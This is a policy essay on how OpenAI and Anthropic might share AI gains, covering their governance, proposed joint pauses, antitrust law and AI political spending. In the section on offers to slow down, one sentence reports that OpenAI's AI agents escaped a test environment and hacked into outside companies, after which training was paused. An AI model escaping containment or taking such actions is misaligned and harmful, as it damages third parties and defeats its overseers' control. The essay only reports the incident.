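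The timing of OpenAI's own listing remains uncertain. The company had filed to go public by June, according to Parekh. Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. A month later, Altman said the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, which equals about two days of OpenAI's compute commitments at their average rate. The Foundation's grants don't come out of the company's compute budget, so cancelling them wouldn't give OpenAI more money for chips. But most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it could have less to give away if the company gave up growth to treat its staff or the public more generously.

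### Who can overrule the investors

Shareholders who dislike a company's generosity can usually try to replace the directors, sue them or sell their shares. At Anthropic, they have little chance of replacing the directors. Before the listing, Anthropic arranged to issue one special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. If the founders agreed, they could outvote all outside investors combined.

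The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Existing trustees choose new ones, and each serves a one-year term that the Trust can renew without limit. Because the trustees have no financial stake, they could protect a large gift even if the founders lost interest in it. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he regards it as focused on good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

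Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection in court, but going public lowered the shareholding needed to sue them. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors balance investors' financial interests against the company's other obligations if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,000 shares at the IPO price.

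A medium-sized charity could afford that many shares and argue in court that Anthropic had neglected the public, and a hedge fund could just as easily argue that the company had neglected its shareholders. Both would probably lose, because the law generally accepts a balance struck by well-informed directors with no conflict of interest. Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report regularly on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti observes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

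The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and could replace a board that refused to share the company's gains. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be replacing themselves.

None of these arrangements requires either company to pay people who lose their jobs. The founders, trustees and directors may approve a generous plan, which investors would find hard to stop, or they may decide that better AI is enough of a public benefit.

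### Do investors explain the restraint?

Anthropic's need for outside capital limits what it can promise, particularly in cash. Its founders can outvote their investors but can't make them buy more shares, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need even more compute than it has ordered. Promising to give away half its profit would therefore make its next share sale much more expensive.

The cost of computing power and the demands of investors are a poor excuse for leaving the Public Benefit Fund's terms so loose. Anthropic could make the terms binding without ordering fewer chips. Investors have already accepted the 5%, and they couldn't outvote the founders if they objected to firmer terms. A minimum payout of 4% a year wouldn't strain the company's cash either, because the fund could sell shares to pay for it.

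The founders' personal wealth doesn't explain the loose terms very well either. Together they own about 9% of Anthropic and have pledged to give away 80% of that. If the company gave away another $100, they would lose about $9, of which they would have kept less than $2. This assumes that they honour their pledges, which they are free to withdraw. They might still want to keep control of the money because they expect to need it in the race with other labs, or because they trust their own judgement more than an independent board's. They could have either motive even if investors put no pressure on them.

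## Agreements between rivals, and laws that bind them all

If competition stops a lab from sharing its gains alone, the labs could all agree to share, or a law could make all of them pay. Most agreements that labs have publicly proposed concern how fast to build AI rather than who should receive the money, but in them the labs explain what they think competition prevents.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

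In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping that project instead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

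In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise can benefit even the lab that makes it. In the earlier two-team example, the leader was ahead by 0.3, enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 40%. If the second team drops out, the leader can take every precaution and still win, which raises the second team's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.5 and the leader's from 0.6 to 1. But once the leader has slowed down, the second team could rejoin with a safety level of just under 0.7, win, and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. Both teams gain from the promise only if something stops the second team from breaking it.

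Little in the charter would force OpenAI to stop competing with a rival. The company decides for itself whether the rival shares its values and how likely it is to succeed, and the rival has no contract to enforce. The condition for stopping also suits a race with one clear leader better than one in which several labs are a few months apart.

OpenAI left the clause out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote instead, in *Our principles*, that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. OpenAI kept the charter, including the clause, on its website after publishing the new principles, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, went slightly too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step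 aside. But OpenAI would probably have repeated such a drastic promise if it still felt bound by it.

Keeping its promise to stand aside for a rival could cost OpenAI's investors more than any of its other promises, since they would own shares in a company that had stopped competing. It could also cost the public a lot, because the OpenAI Foundation's stake would probably lose much of its value unless the rival paid well for OpenAI's help. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would have a similar problem if Anthropic stopped while others continued. A fund that owned part of every lab would lose much less, because it would also own part of the winner.

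### Offers to slow down together

In its June 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, partly so that "societal structures" could keep up. It expected to slow down too if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It thought that a lab pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic took the same position in its S-1.

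Seven weeks after the essay, employees of rival labs jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that signatories of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios.

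OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement had more than 1,300 signatures by 4 August, when Congressman Gottheimer (2026) gave his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later. An open letter in 2023 had asked for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

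In September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with outsiders checking that every lab complied. They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

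All this is good evidence that people inside the labs believe a company that slows down alone will lose ground. The evidence is weaker because this belief is convenient, since a lab that wants to keep going for its own reasons can also say that its rivals leave it no choice. Labs can stop briefly without agreement from anyone. Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies in the summer.

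Competition could make it hard for labs to slow down without making it as hard for them to share money. A lab that stops training for a year loses a year, whereas giving away 5% of its profit might set its investors back only a few weeks.

A slowdown would still help workers. If a clerk on $50,000 loses her job in 2032 instead of 2030, she earns another $100,000. Governments could use the two years to replace the old computer systems that delay unemployment benefits. But afterwards the clerk would need the same support, and the same shareholders would own the labs. A capital account of $1,000 growing at 5% a year would have gained only about $100 over those two years.

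### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Labs that agreed to pause might break US competition law. In the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

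The legal risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. The labs face little legal risk if each decides for itself under public pressure, because they have made no agreement, but a court might automatically condemn a formal pact.

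As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. Features such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

A good cause might not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a carefully monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would still have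 to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government approved.

Congress could remove the problem by requiring labs to stop at defined danger points, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could use the inquiry they have opened into guidance on cooperation between competitors to explain when a safety agreement would get a full hearing.

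### Would a joint promise to share money be illegal too?

Felstead writes about pauses, but the same principles suggest that a joint promise to share profits would usually be much safer, because labs could give away part of their profits and still compete on price, quality and speed.

The terms of an agreement would affect who pays for it and how a court might see it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that competition has pushed the price of an hour of AI bookkeeping down to its running cost of $4. If the labs all promise 5% of their profits to the public, they can still afford to charge $4. If they all promise 3% of their revenue, the lowest price they can afford to charge rises to about $4.12, and their customers pay the difference. If the labs also agreed to add a 3% surcharge to every bill, a court could easily see it as price-fixing.

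The table gives rough estimates for several joint promises, not legal rulings.

| What the labs agree to do | Effect on competition | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives 5% of its shares to the public | No direct limit on prices or output | Low |
| Each gives 5% of its profits | No direct limit on prices or output | Low |
| Each gives 3% of its revenue | Raises the cost of every sale | Moderate |
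| All add the same surcharge to bills | Fixes part of the price | High |
| All give staff a 32-hour week at full pay | Limits competition for workers | High |
| All refuse to serve firms that dismiss staff | Limits sales | High |
| All pause training | Limits output | High |

A cautious lawyer might still object to the meetings, since rivals who compare profit forecasts could end up discussing prices. The labs could avoid this by having an independent auditor collect the figures from each of them separately.

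The labs can therefore blame antitrust law for some of their inaction, but not all of it. It is a serious obstacle to a joint pause, and it might stop them from agreeing on a shorter working week. It is a much weaker reason for not jointly promising 5% of their shares.

### Checking compliance, and China

According to Anthropic's essay, a pause would be hard to verify because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the chips they use have many other purposes. A lab that secretly kept training could take the lead. An agreement to pause would also need to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments have built inspection systems for nuclear treaties, but these took decades.

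Payments into a joint fund are easier to check than a pause. An auditor can confirm from the share register that a lab has transferred 5% of its shares. Profits are easier to hide than shares, but a listed company like Anthropic already has to publish audited accounts. A lab that cheated on the fund for five years could also repay the missing money with interest, whereas the other labs might never catch up with one that cheated on a pause for that long.

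Competition with China makes both agreements between rivals and laws that bind them harder to achieve, though not equally. American labs and officials fear that if they slow down alone, Chinese developers will take the lead. Some experts told Nolan that the answer is something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and verifies that the other is keeping to them. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require leading labs in several countries to take part.

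Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips, to preserve the American lead. In the race model, a bigger lead can make the leader more careful. If enmity stays at 0.5, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 1. But if the controls also make each side more afraid of the other and enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5, below the original 0.6. Export controls could therefore allow time for a pause or make one harder to negotiate.

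Rivalry with China is a better objection to a rate like the one in the Sanders bill than to the 5% of profits that Altman reportedly suggested. Sharing 5% would give Chinese labs little help, but giving away half would put American labs at a much bigger disadvantage.

### What the labs ask lawmakers for

A law could bind every American lab without raising an antitrust problem, and no lab would have to trust a rival's promise. If competition is the main thing preventing the labs from sharing their gains, we would expect them to push for such a law, but their published priorities mostly concern other things.

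In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three emphasise transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI also wants Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models. Once there is a comprehensive federal law, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same risks.

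In the one sentence on redistribution, OpenAI says it is "committed to working with policymakers" on a more ambitious economic agenda that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets". It names no tax rate, bill or sponsor. The jobs measures it describes in more detail are training, AI literacy and help for small businesses.

In the agenda's section on data centres, OpenAI also asks for "industry-neutral and predictable" taxes. This could conflict with the taxes on automated labour it had suggested exploring two months earlier. A tax on every employer that replaced workers with machines could still be industry-neutral, but a token tax would be harder to describe that way.

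Anthropic's political money also goes to safety. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company wants governments to be able to check labs' safety claims, fine labs that break the rules and block dangerous models. It also wants stricter chip export controls. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions prosperity for everyone as a benefit of AI, but doesn't ask for any tax or income support. It argues that safety comes first because society has to be protected from the risks before it can enjoy the benefits.

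It has a separate framework for the economy and is spending far more on economic research than on Public First Action.

| Who paid | Amount | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Light regulation and one national AI standard |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $25 million | The same |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | Safety rules and export controls |
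| Dario Amodei, to the Public First network | $1 million | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Anthropic, for economic research | $200 million | Studies of measures such as cash payments and capital accounts |

Research could eventually make a good law more likely, but $200 million of research won't persuade a senator to vote for a tax.

### The 2026 elections

The first two rows of the table show donations to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it backs Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money rather than the company's. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has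 invested in OpenAI.

The rival Public First network also supports candidates in both parties. Anthropic restricted its $40 million to education and policy work, so that money can't be used to support candidates. A restricted gift can still help a political movement indirectly, by letting other donors put more of their money into elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei's $1 million was a donation to the network itself.

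The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who later signed the legislators' call for a pacing agreement. In the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

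OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supports in the same month that money from its president, Greg Brockman, helped defeat one of the act's authors. Brockman has also signed an AI safety accord, as The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) points out. Wanting safeguards is consistent with preferring one national law to 50 state laws. But if he mainly wanted a strong national law, it was odd to spend money against a candidate who had helped pass a strong state law.

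Some OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations. Around the start of October, he told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the politics behind his decision. Staff who can change how their president spends his own money might also have some influence over how the company shares its profits.

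AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 congressional races over the election cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest contests lost in November. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

Crypto and AI super PACs together backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners.

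Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost anyway, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI money caused these defeats. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, which spent more than three times as much. It is safer to conclude that the labs and their investors can't easily buy the AI policy they want. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

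### Has any lab campaigned for redistribution?

Critics use the term "regulatory nihilism" for the gap between the industry's big economic proposals and its present lobbying. They suspect that talk of wealth funds and a new social contract gives labs cover while they resist rules that could pass now. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and major donors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. It describes the aim as electing candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies.

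The charge fits Leading the Future better than it fits the labs. OpenAI can answer that it supports three state safety laws and compulsory federal testing. Anthropic has a stronger answer, since it thinks transparency rules are no longer enough and wants governments to be able to block its products. Neither answer deals with redistribution. Both companies have published many ideas about it but have asked lawmakers for much less than they have proposed.

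Neither OpenAI's agenda nor Anthropic's July announcement mentions a draft bill or a campaign budget for a wealth fund, an AI tax or income support. The companies may still have pushed for these policies, because lobbyists often work on bills in private. Altman's reported talks about the 5% idea would count as lobbying for a wealth fund, though talks cost much less than an election campaign.

A lab held back by competition should find such a campaign attractive. In the earlier example of two labs and a public fund, a law requiring both labs to contribute would leave each of them $6 billion a year better off. Raising the chance of that law by one percentage point would be worth $60 million a year to each lab, which is more than Anthropic has given to Public First Action in total. If a campaign that raised the chance by that much cost $100 million, neither lab would gain in the first year by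 paying for it alone, but both would gain if they split the bill. Antitrust law is no excuse for not doing this, because it generally allows competitors to lobby the government together.

Cost isn't much of an excuse either. Anthropic's $40 million equals about five hours of its compute commitments.

There are better explanations for the labs' priorities. They may consider safety more urgent, because a dangerous model could do irreversible harm and mass unemployment has not yet arrived. They may also expect a tax campaign to fail, or to end in a much higher rate than they wanted. If a lab proposed 5%, Congress might settle on 20%, so even a lab that sincerely wanted to pay 5% might stay quiet. If the tax applied to all American labs, though, that lab would be worried mainly about the cost itself, not about losing ground to rivals.

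The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Its Democratic leaders could consider a public stake or an AI tax. Trump could veto either, and has talked only about voluntary stakes. Hearings on a specific bill would give OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to say what rate they would support if their American rivals had to pay it too.
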